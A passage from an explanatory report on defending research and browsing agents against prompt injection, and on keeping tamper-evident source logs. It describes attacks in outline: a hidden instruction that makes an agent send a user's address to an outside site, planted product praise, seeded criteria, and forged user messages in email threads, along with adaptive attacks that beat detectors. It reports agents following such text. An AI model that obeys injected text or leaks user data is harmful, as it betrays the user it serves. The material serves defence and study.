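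Many of the successful injections did not look harmful or openly contradict the user, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many more ordinary pages. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

Chen and colleagues have since run a similar test on BrowseSafe-Guard. The detector checked the Markdown of each page before an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite received it, and the harness replaced any flagged page with a notice. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks.

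| Measure | Without detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Success within 64 attempts, where the goal was to change files, messages or other state | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Legitimate tasks completed on clean pages | 97.9% | 91.2% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the original injections, but the revised ones still succeeded on most tasks. It raised the average number of attempts the attacker needed from about 10 to 17, counting each failed search as 64 attempts. The increase matters if the attacker has to publish each version and wait for an agent to visit, but much less if they can test them in private.

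Of the 862 successful attacks on the protected agent, 848 got past the detector. The other 14 succeeded even though the harness had blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed files, messages or other state, the agent also finished the user's task, so the user would have had no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

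Tests like this are rare for research agents. Luo and colleagues found 14 studies that evaluated a defence for research and search agents, and almost none of them let the attacker adapt to the defence.

### Content without a command

The planted comment on page 23 of the water filter run praises one brand and contains no instructions. A pattern list therefore has no phrase to match. A classifier is trained to separate instructions from other text, and the comment is not an instruction. A judge that looks for malicious instructions can correctly report none. In a known-answer test, nothing in the comment competes with the request to repeat the key, so the detection model returns the key and the page passes. In the second run that *MELON* uses, the agent has no instruction to carry out, so it proposes no suspicious tool call. The damage appears only in the report, which *MELON* doesn't compare.

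The last two columns of the *WAInjectBench* table show the same problem in a test. No detector caught more than 8% of the attack text that contained no explicit instruction. Luo and colleagues tried a detector against agenda seeding, and it flagged none of the pages, whether harmless or the attacker's. It added about 69% to the tokens used in each run without changing the results. They also cite SCI-Defense, a study in which perplexity filters, content-safety classifiers and paraphrasing caught none of the manipulation that worked through meaning alone.

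A stricter threshold would not fix this. An honest owner can praise a filter in the same words as the planted comment, and a detector that examines only the text cannot tell the two apart. They differ in who wrote them and whether they are true, and checking either requires evidence from outside the page.

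## Marking untrusted text and limiting what it can trigger

The planted comment on page 23 of the water filter run reads like an honest one, but the harness has a record that the text came from a web page, not from the user. Several defences use this information while the agent runs. Some mark the text's source for the model and rely on the model to take the mark into account. In others, the harness uses the source to block certain actions, even if the model proposes them.

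### Marks in the text

Spotlighting alters page text so that the model can recognise it, and adds to the system prompt an explanation of the change and an instruction not to obey the marked text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the mark runs through the whole passage. Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

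The Microsoft team generated 1,000 documents with injected text that demanded a one-word reply. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised them, it followed more than half of the injections. A warning in the system prompt barely reduced this rate. Delimiters cut it by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not lower the model's scores on four ordinary language tests, but encoding did, and only GPT-4 handled encoded text well. The experiments used 2023 models and one simple, fixed attack.

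Google later tried a version of spotlighting on Gemini, inserting a special token after every eight characters of an email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the words that trigger the model to follow injected instructions, and that it would probably work less well in some languages. If so, the token helps more by garbling the attacker's wording than by marking where the text came from, and an attacker can look for wording that survives. That may be why the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat spotlighting.

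### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can also train the model to give some messages more authority than others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, compares a model without such a ranking to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's current ranking (system, developer, user, tool) as a rule. Let B₀ be all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i. Going down the ranking,

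Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction only when it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one. Read literally, this rule allows an agent to compare water filters as the user asked and also follow page 17 by sending the address elsewhere, because the user never forbade it. To prevent this, the developer has to add a higher-ranked instruction to use page text only as information.

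The OpenAI team trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that writes a conflicting message, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it. A short program, rather than another model, grades each answer. Average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, but the trained model won 66% of chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 71% before training.

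Models still have trouble ignoring instructions in page text. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models followed the higher-ranked instruction in 84.6% of conflicts between the system prompt and the user, but in only 69.6% of those between the user and a tool's output. The test uses the stricter rule that tool output may never add instructions. Several models resisted injections that called for unauthorised actions better than injections that changed the language or facts of an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 showed this pattern in the tests with revised injections.

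Training a model to rank text by role also makes labelling mistakes more harmful. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained on this hierarchy gives more influence to text that carries a privileged role marker. If a harness lets a page forge such a marker, or puts page text under the wrong role, the training helps the attacker.

StruQ and SecAlign train models to resist injected text. StruQ uses examples that keep the user's request and the data in separate parts of the input. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that ignores the injection. Neither StruQ nor a later version of SecAlign withstood those adaptive attacks.

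To look for side effects of SecAlign, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, gave an email assistant 4,200 pairs of messages. One message in each pair claimed an authority that the user had never granted, and the other made a neutral request. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have replied to either. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54% of the messages claiming authority and 50% of the neutral ones, while its SecAlign version replied to 88% and 85%. In another test, both models refused to act on ordinary injections, but the SecAlign version reported only 55% of them to the user, compared with 90% for the original. The training may have suppressed responses to familiar attack wording without teaching the model what the user had authorised. The result covers one model family, and the original model was already poor at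 this task.

### Approved sites and user confirmation

The simplest limit in a harness is a list of approved sites, which many companies use for their agents. The main weakness of such a list is that strangers can write on approved sites too, through wiki pages, comment fields and third-party widgets. A list for product research, for example, would probably include the forum that hosts page 23. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool built around this weakness.

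A list helps more when it limits where data can go. If the harness lets the agent send forms only to approved shops, the order on page 17 fails. But the harness has to cover every way data can leave. In the EchoLeak attack, described in the same paper, one crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data through images and links that the software loaded automatically.

The harness can also ask the user before each action that has consequences. GitHub's Copilot Chat reads without asking but needs approval for other tool calls. In a browser, even a click can have consequences, so the user gets many requests. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted an average of one to almost four approvals per task, for tasks as small as posting a comment. People who see many such requests may stop reading them.

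### A plan made before reading

A harness can keep untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. In the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, a planning model chooses the tool calls, and the harness stores the results in variables. The planning model can refer to a variable by name but cannot read its contents. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text and extracts what the plan needs.

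CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, applies this strictly. The planning model writes its plan as code, and nothing the agent reads later can alter it. For the water filters, the plan might be to search, open 40 results, extract each filter's price and rating, ask three named shops for delivery costs and write up the comparison. The instruction on page 17 reaches only the second model, which cannot submit a form. The drawback is that the agent cannot adapt its plan to what it finds. If page 12 reports a safety recall, the plan has no step for looking into it.

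### Page 17 under a label check

FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, allows more flexible plans. The harness attaches a label to every piece of data, recording whether its origin is trusted and who may read it. Anything made from several pieces gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. Suppose the user is willing to show the address to three shops:

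| Data | Origin | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request, including the address | Trusted | The user and three shops |
| The text of page 17 | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Whatever the model writes after reading both | Untrusted | The user and three shops |

Before a tool call, the harness can make two checks. The integrity check passes only if the decision to make the call and all the call's arguments are trusted. The confidentiality check passes only if

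R ⊆ S

where R is the set of people or sites that would receive the data and S is the set of permitted readers.

The injected instruction on page 17 leads the model to propose submitting a form that would send the address to an outside site. The proposal fails the integrity check because the model wrote it after reading untrusted text, and it fails the confidentiality check because the outside site is not a permitted reader of the address. The harness therefore blocks the form, no matter how persuasive the injected text was.

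A genuine request to one of the three shops would have the same label. The request fails the integrity check and passes the confidentiality check, so a harness that requires both would block it. Kolluri and colleagues allow a tool that sends data to run if either check passes, which permits the shop's form and still stops the leak.

Opening page 18 is a harder case because a URL can carry data, as the leaks through search tools showed. A careful harness therefore treats opening a page as sending data. Both checks fail here, since the site behind page 18 isn't permitted to read the user's address and the model's context is already untrusted. An agent that read page text directly would have to stop or ask the user after its first page.

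FIDES avoids this by borrowing the variables of the Dual LLM pattern. When a tool returns text with a more restrictive label than the current context, the harness hides the text in a variable, so the context stays trusted. The planning model can have the second model answer a question about the hidden text and restrict the reply to yes or no. A policy may then allow a decision to depend on that reply, since the injected text controls only one bit. Page 17 could cause a false "no" about whether a shop delivers, but could not supply a new destination for the address.

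The guarantee covers data that the agent copies directly into a tool call. Someone who can see which calls the agent makes may still infer something from them, which would be similar to the leaks in *AgentTell*. The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct and the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy.

### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested these checks on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without them, the ordinary agent carried out 152 injections and FIDES allowed 21. Adding the checks reduced both counts to zero, so most of the remaining protection comes from the checks and not from hiding text. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

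| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text recovers some of the performance lost to the checks, except in travel. There, the policy already allows most tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text, and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES rose from 41% to 68% in travel. Many of the banking failures were intended, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow it, which the policy forbids. *MELON* also had trouble with this kind of request.

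The count of zero also depends on what the team treated as a successful attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks. The team reviewed the recorded successes by hand and discounted, among other cases, attacks that changed text without changing the agent's tool calls or leaking data. That is fair for an agent that sends messages and makes purchases, but altered text is the main harm for a research agent.

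Kolluri and colleagues, who include most of the FIDES team, argue that such tables overstate how much these defences reduce task completion. An ordinary agent completes 98.8% of banking tasks only if nobody has to approve its payments, but real products require approval. The team therefore counted the tasks that agents finished without any approval. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, the share was 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asks for approval before every consequential action, 35.5% for the same agent with label checks, and 50.1% for FIDES.

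The paper's agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1%. It runs on top of FIDES but gives the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can avoid calls the harness would block. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user confirms the email once and the agent does all ten. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

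The team also ran Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark in which browsing agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit. Across four models, injections diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But WASP is close to the best case for this design, because its user tasks, posting a comment or upvoting a post, don't require the agent to read what other people wrote. The harness also treated everything except user posts as trusted, including buttons and text boxes. On a page the attacker controls entirely, as in LoginTrap, those labels would be wrong.

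### Why research needs to read first

Costa and colleagues separate tasks by whether one plan can work regardless of what the agent finds. If D is the set of possible page contents and T(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the contents are d, the task is data independent when

⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every d in D

Sending a summary of three emails to a colleague meets this condition, because the tool calls are the same whatever the emails contain. About 43% of AgentDojo's Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks do not meet it. Open-ended research rarely meets it, because the agent chooses its next search based on what it has just read.

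For this reason, Luo and colleagues conclude that CaMeL, FIDES and similar designs can protect the actions around research, such as emailing the finished report, but not the direction of the research. Under a fixed plan, the instruction on page 17 cannot make the agent send the address. The comment on page 23 still passes through the second model into a summary, and from there into the comparison. If the planning model reads the comment to follow up on it, its context becomes untrusted. The harness can then forbid purchases, but it must still allow searches for the research to continue, and the next search may be for the brand the comment praised.

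Luo and colleagues' provenance tagging tries to protect the direction of research by tracking where an idea came from. Before each follow-up search, the harness checks the query for a named concept, meaning an acronym or a capitalised phrase. If only one site has mentioned that concept so far, the harness tags the search as prompted by a single source. It then labels the pages the search returns and instructs the agent not to let claims or criteria that rest only on those pages decide the conclusion. The reasoning is that pages found by searching for a concept will mention it, so their agreement is no evidence that the concept matters.

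The tag did not worsen the agents' choices when there was no attack. The harness wrongly tagged 3.8% of cases, and token use rose by about 1%. Under agenda seeding, which uses an invented criterion, the share of runs that chose the right product rose from 73% to 78%. The benefit was small because only 21% of attacked runs triggered a tag. Often the agent's first, general searches had already returned more than one of the attacker's pages.

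An attacker who knows about the tag can make it even less useful by repeating the invented criterion on a second site. When Luo and colleagues did this, tagging lowered the attacker's success only from 18.8% to 17.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One person can set up several sites, so counting sites is a poor test of independence. They suggest looking at links between publishers, the history of each page and when a claim first appeared.

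### The dispute over whether a full solution exists

Developers have mostly reported reducing prompt injection rather than eliminating it. Anthropic called the problem far from solved in November 2025, though its later models resist injections much better. After OpenAI's training, about 12% of the human attacks on GPT-5-Mini still succeeded, and Google lists a weakness of spotlighting along with its benefit. Researchers who build limits into the harness make a stronger claim. Kolluri and colleagues write that, with correct labels and policies, information-flow control provably eliminates prompt injection, in the sense that untrusted data cannot influence consequential actions.

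Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that separating instructions from data misses a class of attacks. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The sentence about approval is a claim, and the right action depends on whether it is true. An agent will refuse genuine refunds if it ignores such claims and pay fraudsters if it accepts them.

The proof compares a situation where the claim is true with one where an attacker has invented it. If the agent cannot check the claim, it observes the same thing in both situations and must act with the same probability p. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so reducing one raises the other by the same amount.

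To show that this matters in practice, they had a model write and revise emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had authorised the assistant only to read. It sent an unauthorised reply in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios when the emails were revised, compared with 0.67% when they were not. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside the email thread. The best emails worked 63.3% of the time when sent unchanged to GPT-5.4.

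This assistant relied on its model's judgement. A harness with an integrity check would have stopped the replies, because the forged message came in an email and not from the user. But it would also have stopped a reply to a genuine approval sent by email, unless the user endorsed the email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that asking the user, or verifying a sender's identity cryptographically, can resolve such cases. They also acknowledge that their proof does not show that an agent will always face claims it cannot check.

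The two sides therefore agree that tighter limits block some legitimate work, but disagree about how much. The WASP results support the system designers' view for simple tasks where the user's wishes are clearly separate from other people's text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents take on longer jobs with less supervision. The banking results already show that strict limits can block legitimate work when the user wants the agent to act on something it reads.

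User endorsement helps even less in product research. Prudentia could ask the user to endorse the comment on page 23 before using it, but the user has never met the writer and is no better placed than the agent to judge whether the praise is honest.

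## What a source log records and how it is protected

If the water filter report recommends the wrong brand, the user can still find out why, as long as there is a record of what the agent read. How much they can trust that record depends on whether the model or the harness wrote it.

### Records from the model and from the harness

A research agent usually ends its report with a list of sources. The model writes this list the same way it writes the rest of the report, so it can leave out pages it read or cite a page for a claim that the page does not support. An injection can also include an instruction to leave a page off the list. Omissions are common even without such an instruction. In about a fifth of the WARP runs with STORM, the agent retrieved the page with the planted text but did not cite it, so a reader who checked every citation would have missed that page. Co-STORM cited the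 page whenever it was retrieved.

Every page request goes through the harness, which can record each one in a source log without relying on the model's account. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such records "instrumented". They call a model's own statements about its run, including its citations and stated reasoning, "declared". They rate these as the weakest evidence, since a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions.

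The survey also has a category for links that a person or another model infers afterwards. The harness can record that the comment on page 23 was in the model's input when it wrote its recommendation. But a person or another model would have to infer whether the recommendation would have been different without the comment, because no log entry can establish that.

A harness's log can also be incomplete. If the model's provider runs the web search on its own servers, the developer's harness can log only what the provider sends back. An agent that can run its own code may download a page without using the browser tool. Forcing all traffic through one monitored connection would record that download, but not how much of the page reached the model.

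### The entry for page 17

The table lists the fields of a thorough source log, with an invented entry for page 17.

| Field | Question it helps answer | Entry for page 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Search query | What was the agent looking for? | "under-sink water filter comparison" |
| Results returned | Which pages could it have opened? | Ten results, of which it opened the third |
| Address after redirects | Which page did it actually reach? | The address in the results, then a final address on another site |
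| Time | When did it read the page? | 3 December 2026, 14:32:07 UTC |
| Request identity | How did the agent appear to the site? | Browser name, network address and language, not logged in |
| Exact content received | What did the server send? | 212 kilobytes of HTML, stored in full |
| Page view given to the model | What did the model read? | The whole page as Markdown, stored separately |
| Content hash | Has a stored copy changed since? | One hash for each of the two copies |
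| Detector result | Did a detector find signs of an attack? | Score 0.81, threshold 0.50, flagged but passed on |
| Following action | What did the agent do next? | Submitted a form containing the user's address to an outside site |
| Links to sub-agents | Which agents received the text? | The main agent only |
| Links to memory | Did any of the text outlast the run? | Nothing saved |

The query and results are most useful for research agents. If the agent searches for a brand the user never mentioned, an earlier page probably suggested it. The list of results also shows which pages the agent passed over, so an auditor can tell whether better evidence was available.

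A site can send different pages to different visitors, so an auditor who wants to repeat a request needs to know how the agent identified itself. The page may depend on the visitor's country, language or login, or the site may be cloaking an injection so that only agents receive it.

The entry has two copies of page 17. The auditor needs the HTML to see that styling hid the instruction from visitors, and the Markdown to see the ordinary-looking paragraph that the model read. If the harness opens pages a part at a time, the entry should also record which lines the model received. Since page 17 may later drop out of the model's context, a complete trace also records the model's input at each step.

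An action logged right after a page suggests but does not prove that the page caused it. The form came right after page 17, but an agent may act on an injection many steps later, and what it does right after reading a page may be unrelated to that page. The survey therefore leaves the order of events out of its list of provenance relations.

The links to sub-agents and memory help an auditor trace delayed effects that a log of a single run would miss. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how hostile text can enter an agent's long-term memory in one session, cause no harm there, and change what the agent does in a later one. An auditor looking only at the later session would see a strange action but not the page that caused it. If each saved note includes the identifier of the log entry it came from, the auditor can trace it back to the page.

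Li and colleagues rated types of record on how well each helps an auditor answer six questions about an attack. They rated ordinary event logs as partly useful for finding where the attack entered, whether it persisted and what damage it did, but as no help in finding how it changed the agent's reasoning, whether it spread to other agents, or why it triggered an action. They gave their own format full marks on all six questions, but they also chose the questions, so the comparison is more useful as a list of what to record than as a test of their format.

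An auditor also needs to know which system read the pages. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank investigating bad mortgage advice from its chatbot. The bank must find out which model version, prompt template and settings were live that day, and who approved them. They note that this information is often scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. A browsing agent's harness can save these details once per run, along with the version of the detector. Otherwise, an auditor who replays page 17 on a newer model may see that model ignore the injected instruction and wrongly conclude that the page was harmless.

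### Why an address is weak evidence

Some logs contain only the address of each page and the time of the visit. This takes almost no space, but it relies on an auditor being able to open the address later and see what the agent saw.

Reloading a page later often fails to recover an injection. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded their pages after three months, 36% of the injections in ordinary page elements had gone or were on pages that would not load. Most of those injections came from site operators, who had little reason to remove them. An attacker who plants an injection in a forum comment can delete it as soon as it has worked, and a moderator may delete it first.

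A page that still loads can be just as misleading. In the WARP tests, only the agent's copy of the page contained the planted words. An auditor who opened the address would have found a harmless discussion and might have concluded that the model had made up the restaurant it recommended.

Public archives sometimes have a copy of a page that the log did not save. However, the nearest copy may have been made months before or after the agent's visit, and archives do not cover pages behind a login. The archive's crawler also visits under its own identity, so a site that varies its content by visitor may have sent the crawler a different page from the one it sent the agent.

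A hash is of limited use without a snapshot. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text, and any change to the text produces a different string. If an auditor finds a copy of page 17 elsewhere, a matching hash shows that the copy is exactly what the agent received. A mismatch is much less informative, because many pages contain a clock, a view counter or a rotating advertisement and change with every visit. An auditor also can't reconstruct the text from its hash, so only a snapshot preserves the hidden instruction.

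### Formats for the log

WARC (Web ARChive) is an international standard for storing web pages. Libraries use it, and Common Crawl publishes its archive in it. A WARC file is a series of records, each with a header that gives the address, the time and a unique identifier. One record can contain the agent's request and another the server's exact response, including the HTTP headers. The standard also has a record type for converted versions of other records, which could hold the Markdown that the model received.

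WARC's main weakness for this purpose is that it stores what servers send, while many pages use scripts to assemble their text afterwards. Replaying the scripts later may give a different result, particularly if they check the time or contact another server. The harness should therefore also save the rendered page, including any screenshots the model used.

W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes how things came to exist. It has entities (such as page 17 or the finished report), activities (such as fetching or summarising), agents (the people or software responsible) and standard relations between them. A PROV record could show that the harness fetched page 17 and that the model used it in writing the report. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that PROV has no relation for one text supporting or contradicting another, so a developer who wants to record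 that has to extend it.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard that software companies use to follow a request through many programs. It represents a run as a trace made up of spans. Each span is one operation, such as a search or a page fetch, with a start time, an end time, a list of attributes and a link to the operation that started it. These links can be used to group everything a sub-agent does under the span in which the main agent called it.

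A developer can combine the three. OpenTelemetry spans would record the sequence of steps in the water filter run, and the span for page 17 would contain the identifier of the WARC record that holds the snapshot. An auditor could then add PROV statements about what influenced what.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

If the log is a file on the user's computer and the agent can run commands there, an injected instruction can make the agent edit the log. The harness should therefore send each entry to a separate service as soon as the event happens, using a credential that the agent cannot read. The storage should be append-only, meaning that the credential allows adding entries but not changing or deleting them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a database with write-once settings, append-only files backed by an outside timestamping service, or, where several organisations share a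 log, a ledger run by a neutral party.

The company that runs the agent usually controls this storage as well, and it may have reasons to alter the record after an incident. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. In the open-source library that Ojewale and colleagues wrote to demonstrate their design, the hash of entry i is

hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

where eᵢ is the content of the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the entry before it, and ‖ joins the two. SHA-256 is a standard hash function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed value, "GENESIS". Here is a log of three entries, with invented four-character hashes in place of the real ones, which have 64 characters:

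| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Page 17 fetched | GENESIS | 4b1d |
| 2 | Form with user's address sent to an outside site | 4b1d | a07e |
| 3 | Page 18 fetched | a07e | 92c5 |

Suppose an employee edits entry 2 to hide the leak, so that the form seems to have gone to a shop. When an auditor's program recalculates the hash of entry 2, it gets a hash other than a07e and reports a mismatch. If the employee deletes entry 2 instead, entry 3 still lists a07e as the previous hash, but entry 1, which now comes before it, has the hash 4b1d.

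A more careful employee would edit entry 2 and then recalculate the hashes of entries 2 and 3. SHA-256 is public and needs no secret key, so the employee can do this in a fraction of a second. The new chain is consistent, and only someone who had already noted down the old final hash, 92c5, could tell that it now ends in a different value, say e63a. Removing entry 3 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves. The auditor therefore also needs the latest hash from a source that the company does not control. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log, which is too strong if the auditor has only the chain.

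The usual remedy is to regularly send the latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service, an auditor or the customer. If the company does this every hour, it cannot rewrite entries more than an hour old without detection. Ojewale and colleagues mention this practice, called anchoring, as an option for stronger protection, along with digital signatures that identify who wrote each entry.

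Even a well-anchored chain proves only that the entries have not changed since the hash was sent out. The chain for pages 17 and 18 would still pass every check if the harness had never logged the form or had stored the wrong version of page 17, or if a hijacked agent had added false entries during the run. To keep the log complete, the harness has to route every tool call through the code that writes it. An auditor can partly test for gaps by comparing the log with an independent record, such as the network provider's count of requests.

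### How many systems protect their traces

The survey by Wang and colleagues grades traces as logged, tamper-evident or attested. A logged trace is an ordinary file or database that its owner can edit. A tamper-evident trace shows signs of later changes. An attested trace also carries proof that an outside party can check without trusting the owner.

The survey found no mention of tamper evidence, signing or attestation in the published descriptions of the tracing systems it compared. As described, these systems would let whoever runs the agent edit, cut or reorder the traces. That is acceptable when developers debug their own software, but an outside auditor has to trust the operator's account of what happened.

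The finding covers only what research papers report, so some systems may have protections that their papers leave out. The survey also selected its papers by following citations from 15 starting works, and it has little coverage of commercial products. Still, technical difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap. The library by Ojewale and colleagues adds a hash chain to existing software with a few lines of code, and the survey cites their paper as part of a recent push for better audit trails. Developers build most tracing tools for their own debugging, where nobody has a motive to falsify the record.

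### Storage and retention

Snapshots are fairly cheap to store. At roughly four characters per token, the HTML pages that Enomoto and colleagues measured would take about 0.23 megabytes each, so a run that saved 40 of them would need about 9 megabytes before compression. The same 40 pages would take about 1 megabyte as accessibility trees. A service with 10,000 such runs a day that kept the HTML for six months would hold about 17 terabytes, which would cost around $330 a month at a typical cloud storage price of two cents per gigabyte per month.

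Saving images and scripts raises the storage estimate, because a modern page with everything it loads is often several megabytes. The developer can save space by storing identical content once and pointing to it from each log entry. This works well for research agents, since many runs open the same popular pages.

Reading the log is the larger burden. The same service would produce 400,000 page entries a day, or about 73 million in six months. Ojewale and colleagues warn that long-running systems can generate millions of records, and that auditors will need software to summarise them and pick out unusual ones.

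The developer also has to decide when to delete snapshots. To save money, the developer could delete them after a few days unless a detector has flagged the page. This rule would keep the snapshot of page 17 but probably not that of page 23, because detectors rarely flag text without a command. The user may discover that the filter is poor only after months of use, when the snapshot has already been deleted. Keeping every page the agent read for a fixed period avoids this problem, but it also means storing more private material.

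### Private data in the log

A full log can be more sensitive than the agent's report. An agent in the user's own browser may read their email, bank statements and medical appointments, and a harness that saves every page will save those too. An intruder who got into the log could then read them all without breaking into each account. According to the survey, traces may also contain credentials, confidential documents and long-term memory.

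Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content to a minimum, preferring metadata to raw text, and redacting what remains. But for page 17, a log containing only metadata would omit the hidden instruction, which is the evidence an auditor most needs. As a compromise, their design allows the main log to contain hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records that fewer people can open. They also recommend logging each time someone reads the log, and warn against using such records to monitor workers.

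This split also lets the developer delete a snapshot later without invalidating the hash chain, provided the chain covers only the snapshot's hash. The hash can still reveal the original text if that text is short and easy to guess. For example, someone with a list of home addresses could hash each one and look for a match. To prevent this, the harness can add a random string to the text before hashing and delete that string together with the text.

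Redaction works best when it leaves a meaningful label. If the harness replaces the address in the form with "user's home address", an auditor can see what kind of information leaked without learning where the user lives. More broadly, though, the survey notes that the material a company removes for privacy may be exactly what an outside checker needs. It suggests that a company could commit publicly to the structure of a trace, meaning its steps and their order, without revealing the contents. A checker could then detect deletions and reordering but could not tell what page 17 contained.

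### What search queries give away

Even a log stripped of page text can reveal private information through its search queries. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an observer could learn from the queries alone. The observer might be a search company, a browser extension or the logging system itself.

The benchmark has 1,001 chains of linked questions. Most require an agent to move between a company's private files and the public web, using the answer to one question to answer the next. In one example, the agent finds in the files that a grocery company's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020. It then searches the web for something else that involves the 15% figure. Each query looks harmless, but someone who sees all the queries can work out the growth figure. The companies and their documents are synthetic.

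A second model plays the observer. It receives the agent's web queries in order and tries to recover facts from the private files. A run counts as leaking if the observer gets at least one fact fully or partly right. The team tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before and after two kinds of training:

| Version of the agent's model | Chains answered fully | Runs that leaked | Web queries per chain |
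|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained only to answer correctly | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained to answer correctly and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for accuracy alone made the leak worse, partly because the agent searched more. The privacy training penalised a set of queries if it revealed something by itself or added to what earlier queries had revealed. After this training, the agent named the company in 17% of its queries, down from 43%, and was almost as accurate as the version trained for accuracy alone. Telling the original model to be careful reduced leaks only to 25.5%.

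Gurung and colleagues describe their setup as close to a worst case, since the observer gets every query from one task, in order, with nothing else mixed in. A search company that receives many users' queries through one shared connection would have a harder job. But this worst case is normal for anyone who can read a good source log, because the log separates the runs and puts each run's queries in order. The log also contains the pages the agent opened, which the observer in the study never received.

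The results also depend on how capable the observer is. On a sample of 100 chains, the team's usual observer and judge, StepFun-3.5-Flash, found leaks in 38% of the original model's runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 found them in 52%. Logs that look safe today may reveal more to a stronger model in a few years, which is a reason not to keep them indefinitely.

A harness can filter names out of queries before sending them. Together with the privacy training, a filter that removed every named entity cut leaks to 1.1%, but the agent then fully answered only 52.6% of the chains. A developer could instead let the agent search normally and filter only the stored log. This would not affect the agent's answers, but it could remove evidence that an auditor needs. In the water filter run, a later search for the brand that the comment praised might show that page 23 had influenced the agent, but with every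 name removed, an auditor could not tell that search from any other.

### What users of commercial agents can see

Commercial research products usually show users the sources they cite, and some also summarize the steps they took. Users do not get a list of every page the agent fetched or a copy of what it received, so they do not have a source log. Zhang and colleagues could count only citations when they compared Gemini Deep Research with OpenAI Deep Research. The companies may keep fuller records on their own servers, but a user who suspects a planted page cannot consult those records.

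Organisations that run their own agents have more options. The survey describes frameworks such as AgentOps and AgentTrace, which collect structured traces of each run for developers to inspect. Li and colleagues built a plug-in for the agent software OpenClaw that assembles a record for security audits while the agent works. These tools record whatever the developer connects to them, so the developer must still decide whether to save full page content.

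### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

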